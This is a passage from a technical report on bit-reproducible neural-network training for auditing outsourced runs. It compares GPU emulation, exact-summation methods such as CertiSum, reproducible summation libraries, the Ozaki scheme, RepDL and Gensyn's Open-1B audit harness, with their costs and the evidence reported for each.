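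The optimizer applies the same formula to each weight separately, so the only long sum is the gradient norm used for clipping. FP32 additions and multiplications follow the IEEE standard on both CPUs and GPUs. The auditor still has to know which operations the compiler fused and whether it used approximate square roots and divisions. *Hawkeye* points to a library that reproduces NVIDIA's approximate functions on a CPU.

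In practice, audits of training still rely on matching machines. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, reproduces training bit for bit by restoring the random-number state and the full optimizer state and using deterministic kernels. It has shown this only when the auditor's hardware and software match the trainer's. *ReplayAudit* also tried integer arithmetic, which gives the same bits on CPUs and GPUs, but ran into overflow and too narrow a range of values.

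### The cost of emulation

A training step has to process every token in the batch before it can produce a single weight gradient. In Donaghy and colleagues' run, one step had 4.72 million tokens. For a model with 1.6 billion weights, at about six operations per weight and token, this comes to

6 × 1.6 × 10⁹ × 4.72 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁶ operations

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. *Hawkeye*'s simulator took 48.2 seconds to do this under Hopper's rules on an Apple laptop chip. At that rate, the matrix products of one training step would take the same chip about six months.

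Cankaya's estimate is far more optimistic. It assumes that a 192-core server processor sustains 60% of its peak speed of 27 trillion operations per second, and that emulation slows the work by a factor of at least ten. At exactly ten, one such processor would finish the step in about eight hours, some 570 times as fast as the laptop chip. The server processor has many more cores, and *Hawkeye*'s code is an unoptimized baseline. But Cankaya did not measure the factor of ten, so the step could take much longer.

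Checking inference takes less computation than checking training because each answer can be checked separately. Cankaya calculates that recomputing 3,200 sequences a day, each 6,000 tokens long, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about three server processors, or 30 with the tenfold allowance. An auditor can choose which training steps to check, but reproducing the weights after a step requires recomputing the whole batch. A simulator that ran on GPUs would help, but *Hawkeye* leaves this to future work.

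### Keeping up with new chips and software

Each new chip needs its own rules, and someone needs access to the chip to find them. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, published in September 2026, has no model of CDNA4, the AMD generation after CDNA3, because the researchers could not get a CDNA4 GPU to test. Cankaya's function tables and kernel catalogue also require a GPU of the right model, but only once, and the auditor can work without it after that.

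Software changes more often than hardware, and updating it can also change the result. NVIDIA guarantees bit-identical results from cuBLAS only within one version, on GPUs with the same architecture and number of multiprocessors. The forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0* quotes this guarantee from NVIDIA's manual. Cankaya found identical results on an A100 under versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, but the model's internal values differed by 1% to 5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1.

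A trainer who updates the software partway through a run must therefore record the step at which it changed, and the auditor needs a working emulator for each version. Freezing the software for the whole run would be simpler, but it would prevent the trainer from installing faster kernels or fixing bugs.

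## Sums that are exact in any order

An auditor who emulates a trainer's GPU has to know the chip, kernels and software versions, because they affect how intermediate sums are rounded. These details don't matter if every intermediate sum is exact. Exact addition is associative, so every order gives the same total. Rounding that total with RNE then gives the same BF16 number on every machine, as long as the auditor and trainer agree on whether to round directly to BF16 or to FP32 first.

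The sum of 1, 2⁻⁸, 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁴, which had two possible BF16 results with an FP32 accumulator, has only one with an integer accumulator. In units of 2⁻²⁴, the terms are 16,777,216, 65,536, 1 and 1, which add up to 16,842,754 in every order. The total is 1 + 2⁻⁸ + 2⁻²³, which RNE rounds to 1.0078125.

FP32 can represent that total too. But just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can represent only even integers, so it has to round the partial sum 16,842,753, which includes only one of the small terms. An accumulator must therefore be able to represent exactly every partial sum that any order could produce, as well as the final total.

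### How long a sum can be

Integers from −128 to 127 have products no larger than 16,384 in magnitude. A 32-bit integer accumulator holds values up to 2³¹ − 1, so it can add any 131,071 such products without overflowing. This is enough for most layers. The longest sum in the image classifier ResNet-50 has 4,608 products (Johnson, 2018, *Rethinking floating point for deep learning*). A weight gradient over a batch of 4 million tokens would need 31 separate sums, which a 64-bit accumulator could then add together.

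Floating-point accumulators have less room. Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues (2026), in *AWE*, give the limit for integers stored in a floating-point format and added in FP32. If the inputs are no larger than A and B in magnitude, every sum is exact for up to

K = ⌊2²⁴ / (A · B)⌋ terms

| Inputs | Accumulator | Longest sum that is always exact |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers, −128 to 127 | 32-bit integer | 131,071 |
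| Integers from −127 to 127, stored as BF16 | FP32 | 1,040 |
| BF16 numbers, if all had the same exponent | FP32 | 258 |
| BF16 numbers with any exponents | FP32 | 1 |
| MXFP4 numbers, if all had the same scale | FP32 | 116,508 |

The second row matters because hardware for 8-bit integers is becoming less common. Hayashi and colleagues note that the newest matrix instructions on NVIDIA's B300 have no 8-bit integer version, although those on the B200 do. A trainer with a B300 could store the integers as BF16 numbers and split each sum into blocks of 1,024 terms, or it could write each integer as three 4-bit digits and multiply the digits on the chip's fastest matrix units. Multiplying every pair of digits takes nine matrix products, but Hayashi and colleagues found an encoding that takes six. At the published peak speeds, those six products together take as long as one BF16 product on the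 B300 and three times as long as one 8-bit integer product on the B200. These figures exclude the time to prepare the digits and combine the results.

Differences in exponent make exact sums difficult in BF16. A BF16 significand is an integer up to 255, so the product of two can need 16 bits. Two such products fit together in FP32's 24 bits only if their scales differ by a factor of at most 256. A larger spread anywhere in the sum can force a partial sum to round.

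In MXFP4, a 4-bit format, each element is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a sign, and every block of 32 elements shares a power-of-two scale. Doubling each element gives an integer of magnitude at most 12, so the product of two doubled elements is an integer of magnitude at most 144. *Exploring FPGA designs for MX and beyond* (2024) explains that hardware can factor the shared scales out of the sum and add these products exactly as integers. The MXFP4 standard does not require this, so two chips that follow it can return different bits.

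### How CertiSum checks a sum

CertiSum, which Rhyner and colleagues presented in November 2026, uses the fact that ordinary MXFP4 products are often already exact. It runs the GPU's normal kernel, checks whether rounding could have occurred in any order of addition, and recomputes the outputs that fail the check.

The block scales make the check necessary. For one output, let x and y be the two rows of MXFP4 numbers that the GPU multiplies. CertiSum takes half the smallest scale of any nonzero block in x as the unit λₓ, and does the same for y. Every element is then a whole number of units:

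xₖ = λₓ aₖ and yₖ = λᵧ bₖ

The output is λₓλᵧ times the sum of the integers aₖbₖ. The sum is exact in every order if

T = Σₖ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

The absolute values ensure that no partial sum can exceed T, even if large positive and negative terms later cancel. Rhyner and colleagues also require λₓλᵧ to lie between 2⁻¹²⁶ and 2¹⁰³, so that no partial sum is too small or too large for an ordinary FP32 number.

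If all the scales are equal, T is at most 589,824 for a sum of 4,096 terms, far below the limit of 16,777,216. But if the combined scale of one pair of blocks is 4,096 times the smallest, that pair alone could add 18.9 million to T. Whether a sum is exact therefore depends on the data.

When the condition holds, truncation inside matrix units doesn't change the sum, because there are no low bits to drop. This assumes the unit keeps at least 24 significant bits when it aligns the products. Rhyner and colleagues treat this as a property to test on each chip.

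Computing T for every output would take about as much work as the matrix product itself. CertiSum instead collects three numbers for each row while it converts the row to MXFP4: the sum L of the absolute values, the largest absolute value M, and the sum Q of the squares. For any two rows,

T ≤ min{ LₐM_b, MₐL_b, √(QₐQ_b) }

Suppose a is (12, 1, 0, 2) and b is (1, 3, 12, 4). Then T is 12 + 3 + 0 + 8 = 23. The row statistics are L = 15, M = 12 and Q = 149 for a, and L = 20, M = 12 and Q = 170 for b. The three bounds are 180, 240 and about 159, and the check uses the smallest. That is about seven times T, but CertiSum can compute it from six stored numbers, however long the rows are. CertiSum keeps the statistics for weights until the next optimizer update.

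If this bound is too high, CertiSum can try two tighter ones. It can apply the same formulas to each block of 32 elements and add up the results. It can also compute T directly by rerunning the GPU's own matrix product with all the signs removed.

That second product might itself round, but it can still show that T is below 2²⁴. If T is 2²⁴ or more, some partial sum must reach 2²⁴ units, which FP32 can represent exactly. The remaining terms are all positive or zero, so adding them cannot bring the computed total back below 2²⁴, whether the chip truncates or rounds to nearest. A result far enough below 2²⁴ therefore proves that T is below it too. CertiSum allows a margin of 2⁻⁷ for the conversion of the result to BF16.

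### Recomputing and merging

CertiSum has three ways to recompute an output that fails the checks:

- It can split the sum into pieces short enough to pass, then add the pieces exactly.
- It can add the products in FP64, which is exact as long as no partial sum can reach 2⁵³ units.
- It can use an integer made of eighteen 32-bit words, which is wide enough for any combination of MXFP4 scales in sums of up to about 33 million terms.

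Failing the checks doesn't mean that the original output was wrong. It only means that some order of addition might have rounded.

When several GPUs share a sum, each must send its partial sum unrounded. Suppose one GPU has 2²⁴ + 1 and another has −2²⁴. If the first rounds to FP32 before sending, the extra 1 disappears and the total is 0 instead of 1. CertiSum sends the parts as 32-bit integers or FP64 numbers, after checking that their absolute values add up to less than 2³¹ or 2⁵³ units, respectively. It rounds only after merging them all.

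Even with exact addition, different layouts are only guaranteed the same sum if they add the same terms. MXFP4 makes different terms likely because an element's scale depends on which other elements share its block. If each GPU formed blocks from its own part of a matrix, moving the dividing line could change the scales and thus the 4-bit values. To prevent this, CertiSum assigns elements to blocks by their position in the whole matrix, and the layout may divide a matrix only at multiples of 32. The division of the loss by the number of tokens must also come after the gradients are merged, unless that number is a power of two.

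Attention needs an extra step because its output is a quotient. For each query, CertiSum adds up the weighted values and the weights separately, merges both sums exactly across GPUs, and rounds the quotient once. Ordinary fused kernels rescale their running sums whenever they find a larger score, so their results depend on the order in which they process the keys. CertiSum instead computes its scaling reference from two blocks at fixed positions in the text.

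The method works only for sums, so it cannot make the results of functions such as exponentials match. Rhyner and colleagues handled these functions individually, using shared lookup tables for two of them and a correctly rounded exponential for the loss. In attention, the NVIDIA and AMD chips compute powers of two differently, but Rhyner and colleagues verified that both produce the same 4-bit numbers for every input that can occur.

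### Tests across vendors and layouts

Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter language model, for 200 steps on web text and again on source code. They used AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, with one GPU and then four. With CertiSum, the losses at every step and the final weights and optimizer values were bit-identical. With the vendors' own MXFP4 kernels, the losses on the two chips differed from the start. The median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, and the largest was 20.1%.

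*Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* does not cover the MI350X's generation, CDNA4, so an auditor relying on emulation would first have had to work out that chip's arithmetic rules. CertiSum requires only that the chip return exact results when they fit in FP32.

In a second experiment, training started on one MI350X and moved every 40 steps to a new arrangement of two or four GPUs, dividing the batch, the text sequences or the model's matrices among them. All 200 losses matched those of a run that stayed on one GPU, as did the saved weights and optimizer values. The same program without exact sums diverged at step 41, immediately after the first move, and its loss later differed by up to 4.2%.

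Neither experiment changed both the vendor and the way sums are split between GPUs. The four-GPU layout in the vendor comparison did not split any sum between GPUs, and the experiment that did split sums used only AMD chips. The proof covers both changes at once, provided its assumptions hold on both chips. The runs were also small, with 4,096 tokens per step in the first experiment and 16,384 in the second, whereas large pretraining runs use millions. At that scale, the longer weight-gradient sums would fail the quick check more often, though the recomputation should still give the right bits.

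### More sensitive without exact sums

Rhyner and colleagues found that MXFP4 training varies more than BF16 training, even though MXFP4 sums are so often exact. When they divided Qwen3-8B-Base among four GPUs instead of two, without CertiSum, 18 times as many of its next-token predictions changed in MXFP4 as in BF16. In their test with 32 questions, 25 of the BF16 answers stayed the same through batching and the move to four GPUs, but none of the MXFP4 answers did.

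The likely reason is that MXFP4 numbers are far apart. If a difference in the last bit of a sum moves a value across the rounding boundary between 2 and 3, the next layer's input changes by half. In BF16, crossing a boundary changes a value by less than 1%. A tiny difference in the largest element of a block can also double the block's scale, so all 32 elements have to be rounded again. A few inexact sums are therefore enough to change the output.

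### What CertiSum costs

Over the 200 steps on web text, 24 bits were enough to add the terms of 99.2% of matrix-product outputs exactly in any order. This figure understates the computation the method needs, because it counts outputs rather than arithmetic. Because the check would rarely succeed for attention and nearly all weight gradients, CertiSum sends them straight to exact kernels, which do 46% to 68% of the matrix arithmetic in a training step. In the forward pass of the linear layers, the normal kernel handles 89% to 99% of the outputs, and fewer than 1% of those needed recomputing.

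The following table gives the time for a training step with CertiSum as a multiple of the time without it. All measurements are from the MI350X and cover three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Compared with | 16,384 tokens | 4,096 or 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The same MXFP4 program without exact sums | 1.12–1.60 | 1.15–1.77 |
| Ordinary BF16 training | 0.81–1.00 | 0.74–1.36 |
| BF16 training in PyTorch's deterministic mode | 0.59–0.89 | 0.70–1.34 |

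(When four GPUs each process their own part of the batch, the token counts are per GPU.)

At the larger size, exact sums make an MXFP4 step take 11.8% to 60.5% longer, but it is still at least as fast as a BF16 step. Anyone willing to train in MXFP4 can therefore have reproducibility across vendors and layouts without training more slowly than in BF16. The added time also depends on the data. In a profiled run, switching from web text to source code made CertiSum's steps 16% to 22% slower, mainly because of the checks and exact kernels, while the other programs' times changed by less than 0.5%.

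None of this helps an auditor check a run that used BF16, and the method is hard to extend to that format. Suppose the elements of two BF16 rows lie between 1/128 and 2. If the unit is small enough to write the smallest elements as integers, the largest elements are about 32,600, and the product of two of them is about a billion, 64 times the limit. Rhyner and colleagues say that even MXFP8, which has shared scales like MXFP4, would pass the check less often because its elements are wider.

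### Very long accumulators

The most direct way to add BF16 products exactly is to sum them in a fixed-point register that covers their whole range, often called a Kulisch accumulator. *Design-space exploration for the Kulisch accumulator* (Uguen and de Dinechin, 2017) uses the smallest and largest possible products to calculate the minimum width, which is 80 bits for FP16, 554 for FP32 and 4,196 for FP64.

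The same calculation gives 522 bits for BF16. The smallest positive BF16 number is 2⁻¹³³, so the smallest product is 2⁻²⁶⁶, and the largest is just below 2²⁵⁶. A sign bit and room for the carries from a million terms bring the width to 543 bits, so each output needs seventeen 32-bit words instead of one. BF16 needs almost as long a register as FP32 because the two formats have the same exponent range.

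General-purpose processors do not have such registers, which designers considered too slow or too expensive. Uguen and de Dinechin built one for FP32 on a reprogrammable chip. It used ten times the resources of ordinary floating-point addition but finished a long dot product 25 times faster, because it could accept a new term every clock cycle.

Liguori (2024), in *Procrastination Is All You Need*, describes a circuit that avoids shifting every number across hundreds of bits. It keeps a separate small register for each exponent, or for each group of neighbouring exponents, and adds each significand to the matching register. It shifts and combines the registers only once, after the last term. Liguori estimates that a circuit for summing BF16 numbers needs about 4,800 logic gates with four registers, compared with 5,500 with a single long one. About a third as many bits can change in each cycle,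 which should reduce power use. A version on a reprogrammable chip multiplied 4 × 4 BF16 matrices in every cycle at over 700 MHz.

For very narrow formats, hardware can accumulate sums exactly with little extra power or area. Johnson designed a unit for an 8-bit logarithmic format with a 38-bit accumulator that used 0.96 times the power and 1.12 times the area of an 8-bit integer unit. Anyone training in BF16 would need a new chip or slow software to accumulate exactly.

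### Reproducible summation libraries

Scientific computing has had libraries for order-independent sums for years. ReproBLAS uses the method that Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen (2020), in *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation*, describe:

1. Divide the range of exponents into fixed bins.
2. Cut each number into slices, one for each bin that its bits fall into.
3. Add the slices in each bin separately. A bin is narrower than a floating-point significand, so these additions are exact.
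4. Keep only the few bins with the largest exponents, and combine them into one number at the end.

The method discards the lowest bins, so the total isn't exact. But the largest number in the sum determines which bins it keeps, and that number doesn't depend on the order of addition, so the result is the same on any number of processors. The method also prevents overflow in the middle of a sum. If X is close to the largest representable number, ordinary addition of X, X, 1, −X and −X can produce infinity, minus infinity, an invalid value, 0 or the correct 1, depending on the order.

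The accumulator occupies six words, and adding n numbers takes about 9n floating-point and 3n bitwise operations, compared with n − 1 additions for an ordinary sum. For gradients that GPUs have to exchange anyway, much of this work might be done during the communication. For matrix products the extra work is a serious drawback, because the trainer also has to give up the GPU's matrix units, which use their own method to add products.

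ExBLAS returns the exact sum, correctly rounded. *Reproducibility, accuracy and performance of the Feltor code and library* (2018) explains that ExBLAS stores a running total as several floating-point numbers of decreasing size and uses a long accumulator for whatever they cannot hold. It relies on an operation called TwoSum, which returns both the rounded sum of two numbers and the rounding error. On a machine that keeps three decimal digits, adding 1.00 and 0.004 gives 1.00 with an error of 0.004. Adding another 0.004 brings the stored error to 0.008, and the final result is 1.01 regardless of the order in which the numbers are added.

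Exact summation adds little time for long vectors. *General framework for re-assuring numerical reliability in parallel Krylov solvers* (2023) cites an overhead of 8% on 512 processor cores and less than 2% on 16. Matrix multiplication reuses each number many times, so arithmetic takes up a much larger share of the time, and Rhyner and colleagues cite a slowdown of up to 16 times. These figures come from FP64 work, and the slowdown would probably be larger for training that normally uses BF16 matrix units.

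### Splitting matrices into slices

The Ozaki scheme keeps the matrix units. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) describes three steps: split each matrix into slices that hold a few bits of every element, multiply the slices on a matrix unit without rounding, and add up the results. The slices must be narrow enough for their sums to fit into the accumulator. According to *Performance Enhancement of the Ozaki Scheme on Integer Matrix Multiplication Unit* (2024), the limit for sums of n terms with 8-bit inputs and a 32-bit integer accumulator is

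min(7, ⌊(31 − log₂ n) / 2⌋) bits

This allows the full 7 bits for up to 131,072 terms. FP32 accumulators are more restrictive. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) calculates that they can safely handle slices of only about 6 bits at 4,096 terms.

Researchers developed the scheme mainly to get FP64 results from GPUs that have little FP64 hardware. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2025), from a group at NVIDIA, reports speeds up to 2.3 times that of native FP64 on a GB200 and 13.2 times on the server edition of the RTX Pro 6000. The system examines the matrices to determine how many slices it needs, and switches to native FP64 if slicing would not be accurate or fast enough. Examining the matrices adds less than 10% to the running time.

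Slicing would not make BF16 products faster, because GPUs already multiply BF16 quickly. The work grows with the square of the number of slices. If the elements lie between 1/128 and 2, as in the earlier example, each matrix needs two 8-bit slices and the GPU must compute four integer products. A B200 computes 8-bit integer products twice as fast as BF16 ones, so this takes at least twice as long as an ordinary BF16 product. A wider range, from 1/32,768 to 2, needs three slices and nine products, which take at least 4.5 times as long. This agrees with Yang and colleagues, who estimate that the scheme takes several times the work.

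A trainer could limit the number of slices and drop the lowest bits of very small elements. The result would no longer be exact, but it would still not depend on order if the same bits were always dropped, which requires choosing the slices from the whole matrix. Rhyner and colleagues point out that the system of Schwarz and colleagues chooses slices separately for each call, so dividing the work differently can change the result.

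### Correct rounding in a fixed order

Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *RepDL*, consider order-independent summation too slow for deep learning. Their PyTorch library instead fixes the order of summation and makes every basic operation return the correctly rounded result. Correct rounding allows only one result for a given exponential or square root, so these also match across chips, which exact summation alone does not ensure.

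By default, RepDL adds the terms of each sum sequentially. It can still keep a GPU busy by computing independent outputs in parallel. One convolution layer of ResNet-50 has 802,816 outputs per image, while an A100 has 6,912 CUDA cores. For layers with few outputs, RepDL offers a version that adds terms in pairs, under a different name because its results have different bits. It also gives separate names to formulas that are mathematically equal but round differently, such as the different ways to compute batch normalization.

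Xie, Zhang and Chen describe RepDL's slowdown as mild but give no measurements. RepDL supports only FP32, and they leave lower precision for later because matrix units follow no common standard. Using the same approach for BF16 inputs, with ordinary FP32 instructions adding the products, would lose the speed of the matrix units. The order of addition would also have to stay fixed across GPUs, so GPUs that share a sum would have to pass the running total from one to the next or send all the terms to one place.

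## Open-1B, a training run built to be audited

RepDL fixes the order of every sum, but only in FP32. Donaghy and colleagues applied the same idea to a complete pretraining run that also uses BF16 and 8-bit integers. In September 2026 their company, Gensyn, released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. They trained it on 400 billion tokens using six servers (nodes) with eight H100 GPUs each, for a total of 48.

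The release includes the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. An accompanying program, the audit harness, is meant to replay any step bit for bit on one ordinary machine. It supports NVIDIA GPUs, Apple's chips, and x86 and ARM processors, but not AMD GPUs.

### The same arithmetic on every chip

Open-1B's arithmetic runs on RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations, which Arun and colleagues introduced in 2025. Like RepDL, RepOps computes different outputs of a matrix product in parallel but adds the products within each output one after another. Gensyn's *Internals*, which documents the current kernels, describes summing in fixed-size tiles. A kernel can still change the shape of its output tiles to suit the chip.

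Adding numbers in a fixed order makes rounding errors reproducible but doesn't remove them. If chips add 1, 2⁻⁸, 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁴ from left to right in FP32 and then round to BF16, they all get 1, although the exact sum rounds to 1.0078125. This is enough for an audit because the auditor only needs to reproduce the trainer's result.

Compilers fuse multiplications with additions on some chips and not on others, so Donaghy and colleagues always use separate operations. The choice matters for FP32 inputs, as in the optimizer, but not for BF16 inputs of ordinary size, because their products are exact in FP32.

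Gensyn's documentation says that the current kernels accumulate with fused instructions, the opposite of the rule in the Open-1B report. The two methods would give the same results for products of BF16 numbers but might differ for products of FP32 numbers.

Apple's GPUs set subnormal numbers (nonzero values with magnitude below 2⁻¹²⁶) to zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default. RepOps therefore sets them to zero everywhere. They can easily arise in the optimizer. If a rare word is missing from the training batches, the average m for its embedding shrinks by a tenth at every step. Starting from 10⁻⁶, it becomes subnormal after about 700 steps. The effect on the weights would be tiny, but the state hashes of two machines with different rules would no longer match.

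Averaging can also cause mismatches, because a processor divides by 6 whereas NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6, and the results can differ by one ulp. In the main part of training, each GPU averages over six portions of the batch, each node over eight GPUs, and the cluster over six nodes. Both methods give the same result for eight because it is a power of two. For the other averages, the cluster and the audit harness multiply by the same precomputed reciprocals so that their results match.

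Open-1B generated its initial weights with RepOps's position-based random numbers, which don't depend on the number of threads or the size of the array. Training used no dropout or stochastic rounding, so the only random choices an auditor needs when starting from a later checkpoint are those that determine the order of the data.

### A data stream that ignores the cluster

Donaghy and colleagues build their single stream of windows, W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, in four steps:

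1. A random-number generator, seeded once for the whole run, chooses which of four sources supplies the next document. The sources contain web pages, educational web pages, code, and scientific and mathematical text.
2. Other generators shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. Their seeds come from the run's seed, the pass through the data, the file and a SHA-256 hash of the source's name. Python's built-in hash would not work because it can change each time the program starts.
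3. The program joins the documents into one long stream of tokens, with a separator after each document.
4. It cuts the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens. The model reads 4,096 of them and learns to predict the token that follows each one.

If there are R GPUs, GPU r processes window m when m divided by R leaves a remainder of r. With 48 GPUs, GPU 0 gets windows 0, 48, 96 and so on. With 24, it gets windows 0, 24, 48 and so on. The whole batch contains the same windows for any number of GPUs that divides the batch size evenly.

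So that it can resume the stream later, the program saves how many documents it has taken from each source, how many passes it has made through each source, the state of the generator that chooses sources, and the tokens left over from the last window.

### Replaying one step

The auditor's machine plays the part of each GPU in turn. Take a cluster of two nodes with two GPUs each, where every GPU processes two windows separately. GPU 0 gets windows 0 and 4, GPU 1 gets 1 and 5, GPU 2 gets 2 and 6, and GPU 3 gets 3 and 7. The replay then goes as follows:

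1. The machine computes the gradients for windows 0 and 4, halves each and adds them. The result, g₀, is GPU 0's contribution.
2. It does the same for GPU 1 and adds g₁ to g₀. This completes the first node, so it halves the total and stores it as A.
3. It computes g₂ and g₃ in the same way, adds them and halves the total to get B.
4. It adds A and B and halves the result, which gives the gradient for the step.
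5. It applies the optimizer, hashes the state and compares the hash with the published one.

Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits, g₀ is 1.00, and the other three contributions are 0.004 each. The first node's sum is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, so A is 0.500. The second node's sum is 0.008, so B is 0.004. The final gradient is 0.504 / 2 = 0.252.

A single node with four GPUs would process the same windows on each GPU but add the contributions one after another. Each 0.004 would be rounded away when added to 1.00, and the gradient would be 0.250. Because the gradient sum depends on the cluster's layout, moving the run to a different number of nodes would have changed the weights even though the data stream would have stayed the same.

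The real cluster adds in the same order as the replay. Within a node, each GPU sums one part of the gradient. The GPUs first exchange the pieces they need without adding them, and then each GPU adds its pieces in order of GPU number. Donaghy and colleagues wrote this operation themselves because the order of addition in NVIDIA's library depends on the layout. A sum computed on one device matched the library's to about one part in 10¹¹, but not bit for bit.

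Between nodes, the cluster adds in pairs. With six nodes, whose totals are n₀ to n₅, the result is

((n₀ + n₁) + (n₂ + n₃)) + (n₄ + n₅)

The replay adds two totals as soon as both belong to blocks of the same size, like carrying in binary addition, so it never has to store all six. A full gradient takes about 6.4 GB in FP32, so the harness keeps in memory only the two totals it is adding and moves the others to disk.

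Donaghy and colleagues report no timings for a replay, but their training speeds give an estimate. On one node, each GPU processes about 5,300 tokens per second. At that speed, a single H100 would replay a main-phase step of 4.7 million tokens in about 15 minutes, and one of the double-sized steps near the end in about 30. A device one-tenth as fast would need two and a half hours for a main-phase step. Replaying the whole run on one H100 would take about 2.4 years, so the plan is for many auditors to check different steps.

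Checking most steps also means replaying earlier ones, because the published checkpoints are 100 steps apart. To check the step from 12,349 to 12,350, an auditor has to start at 12,300 and replay 50 steps, which takes an H100 about 12 hours. Auditors could save time by passing finished states to one another, since the recipient can check a state against its published hash before using it.

### Which parts of the run used BF16

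Open-1B is only partly a BF16 run. The following table shows what makes each part reproducible.

| Part of the step | Format | What fixes the bits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers inside the model, both passes | 8-bit integers, 32-bit integer sums | Exact sums |
| Attention weights times values, forward pass | 8-bit integers | Exact sums within each block |
| Attention, backward pass | BF16, with query gradients added as 64-bit fixed-point numbers | Fixed order, and exact sums for the query gradients |
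| Token embeddings and final projection onto the vocabulary | BF16 | Fixed order |
| Normalization and loss | FP32 | Fixed order |
| Gradient sum across GPUs | FP32 | Fixed order |
| Optimizer averages and weight update | FP32 | The same operations for each weight |
| Stored weights | BF16 | One rounding per step |

The longest integer sums in Open-1B's linear layers have 16,384 terms, one for each token a GPU processes at once. This is well below the 131,071-term limit of a 32-bit accumulator, so these layers can use the matrix units at full speed on any chip.

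The integers themselves still depend on floating-point arithmetic. Before each product, the program divides the weights by a scale and rounds them to whole numbers. The scale for each output of a layer is

2 × mean(|w|) / √q

where q is the largest integer in the 8-bit range. The mean is a floating-point sum. If two machines added it in different orders, the scale could differ in its last bit, and a weight near a rounding boundary could become a different integer. RepOps therefore has to fix the order here too.

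In the original version of this method, training adjusts the scales along with the weights. When Donaghy and colleagues tried this, some scales grew larger than the weights they were meant to represent, and after about 2,000 steps the gradients in the first block grew out of control. Recomputing the scales from the weights at every step solved the problem and took about 2% of the step time. It also made stochastic rounding unnecessary.

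A successful replay would be direct evidence about several uses of BF16. One is the final projection, an ordinary BF16 matrix product that accounts for about a fifth of the arithmetic in the model's weight matrices. The replay would also test the BF16 backward pass of attention and the rounding of 1.61 billion weights from FP32 to BF16.

Open-1B did most of its matrix multiplication with integers, so its results would provide little evidence about the usual kind of BF16 training, in which a GPU's matrix units multiply BF16 numbers and add the products by hardware-specific rules. Donaghy and colleagues also built a version with reproducible BF16 kernels throughout, but they report only its speed, measured in tests of 30 steps each.

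### What reproducibility cost

The baseline was the same model in ordinary PyTorch, using BF16, compiled kernels and NVIDIA's matrix library. Speeds are in thousands of tokens per second and were measured without state hashes.

| Nodes | Ordinary BF16 | Reproducible BF16 | Slowdown | Reproducible integers | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 12.2 times | 42.1 | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 11.4 times | 82.7 | 6.5 times |
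| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 10.1 times | 159.7 | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 8.8 times | 217.5 | 5.2 times |

The slowdown shrinks on larger clusters mainly because the baseline, ordinary PyTorch, gets less efficient. It finishes its arithmetic so quickly that the cluster's slow network becomes a bottleneck. With a faster network, the slowdown on six nodes would probably be closer to the one-node figure.

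Reproducible BF16 slows training far more than early results for RepOps suggested. Arun and colleagues found that RepOps made training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take 67% longer on an A100, but they used FP32, where matrix units speed up ordinary PyTorch much less. A library that must return the same BF16 results on an H100 and a laptop processor can't rely on the H100's matrix units, which add products by their own rules. Losing those units probably explains most of the 12-fold slowdown. The slowdown also depends heavily on the chip. On an older T4 GPU, the same FP32 training took 4.7 times as long as it did with ordinary PyTorch.

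Adding gradients in a fixed order contributes much less. In each exchange between nodes, the fixed-order method sends the whole gradient, while NVIDIA's library sends only part of it. For an 804 MB buffer, the fixed-order method took 1.13 times as long as NVIDIA's library on two nodes and 1.59 times as long on four. On six nodes it took 3.54 times as long (2.8 seconds instead of 0.8), because the method needs extra exchanges when the number of nodes is not a power of two.

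Hashing took about 6 seconds per step, or 21% of the total time on six nodes. Over the whole run, this comes to more than five of the 27.8 days of active training. Hashing increased Open-1B's slowdown relative to ordinary PyTorch from 5.2 times to 6.7 times. Donaghy and colleagues hashed the state on the host processor and expect to remove nearly all of this overhead by hashing on the GPUs. Hashing only the published checkpoints would also make the overhead negligible, but an auditor who found a mismatch could no longer tell at which step it began.

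The model also finished training with a loss about 0.2 nats higher than the BF16 baseline's, so it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average (as a geometric mean). The two runs used the same data in the same order but differed in both number format and software. The integer format is probably the cause, since rounding differences alone changed the final loss by less than 0.0005 in Xia and colleagues' small models. A full run with the reproducible BF16 kernels would show whether it is.

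That run might even have been the better choice. On six nodes, reproducible BF16 would have processed about 240 billion tokens in the time the integer version took to process 400 billion. Donaghy and colleagues found that the loss on held-out text fell roughly in proportion to the number of tokens to the power −0.05. If the BF16 loss follows the same curve, stopping at 240 billion tokens would raise it by about 0.06 nats, much less than the 0.2-nat gap between the two formats. By this rough estimate, a reproducible BF16 run was probably within the project's budget.

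### Evidence from replays so far

The best evidence that Open-1B's steps are reproducible comes from the training run itself. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each of which restarted from an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps. Donaghy and colleagues used hashes to check the repeated steps against the earlier ones. This check supports run-to-run determinism on the original cluster. They do not say how many steps they compared, and they give no results from replaying a step on a single machine or on another type of chip.

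Rhyner and colleagues also note that the claim that results don't depend on the number of devices is not supported by any reported replay on a different number. As the example with four GPUs showed, such a replay can work only if it imitates the original layout.

The tools for auditing Open-1B exist, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published an independent replay of any part of the run or a count of the steps checked in the collective audit. In November, the lists of recent news and research on Gensyn's home page, *machines that predict the future*, did not mention the model.

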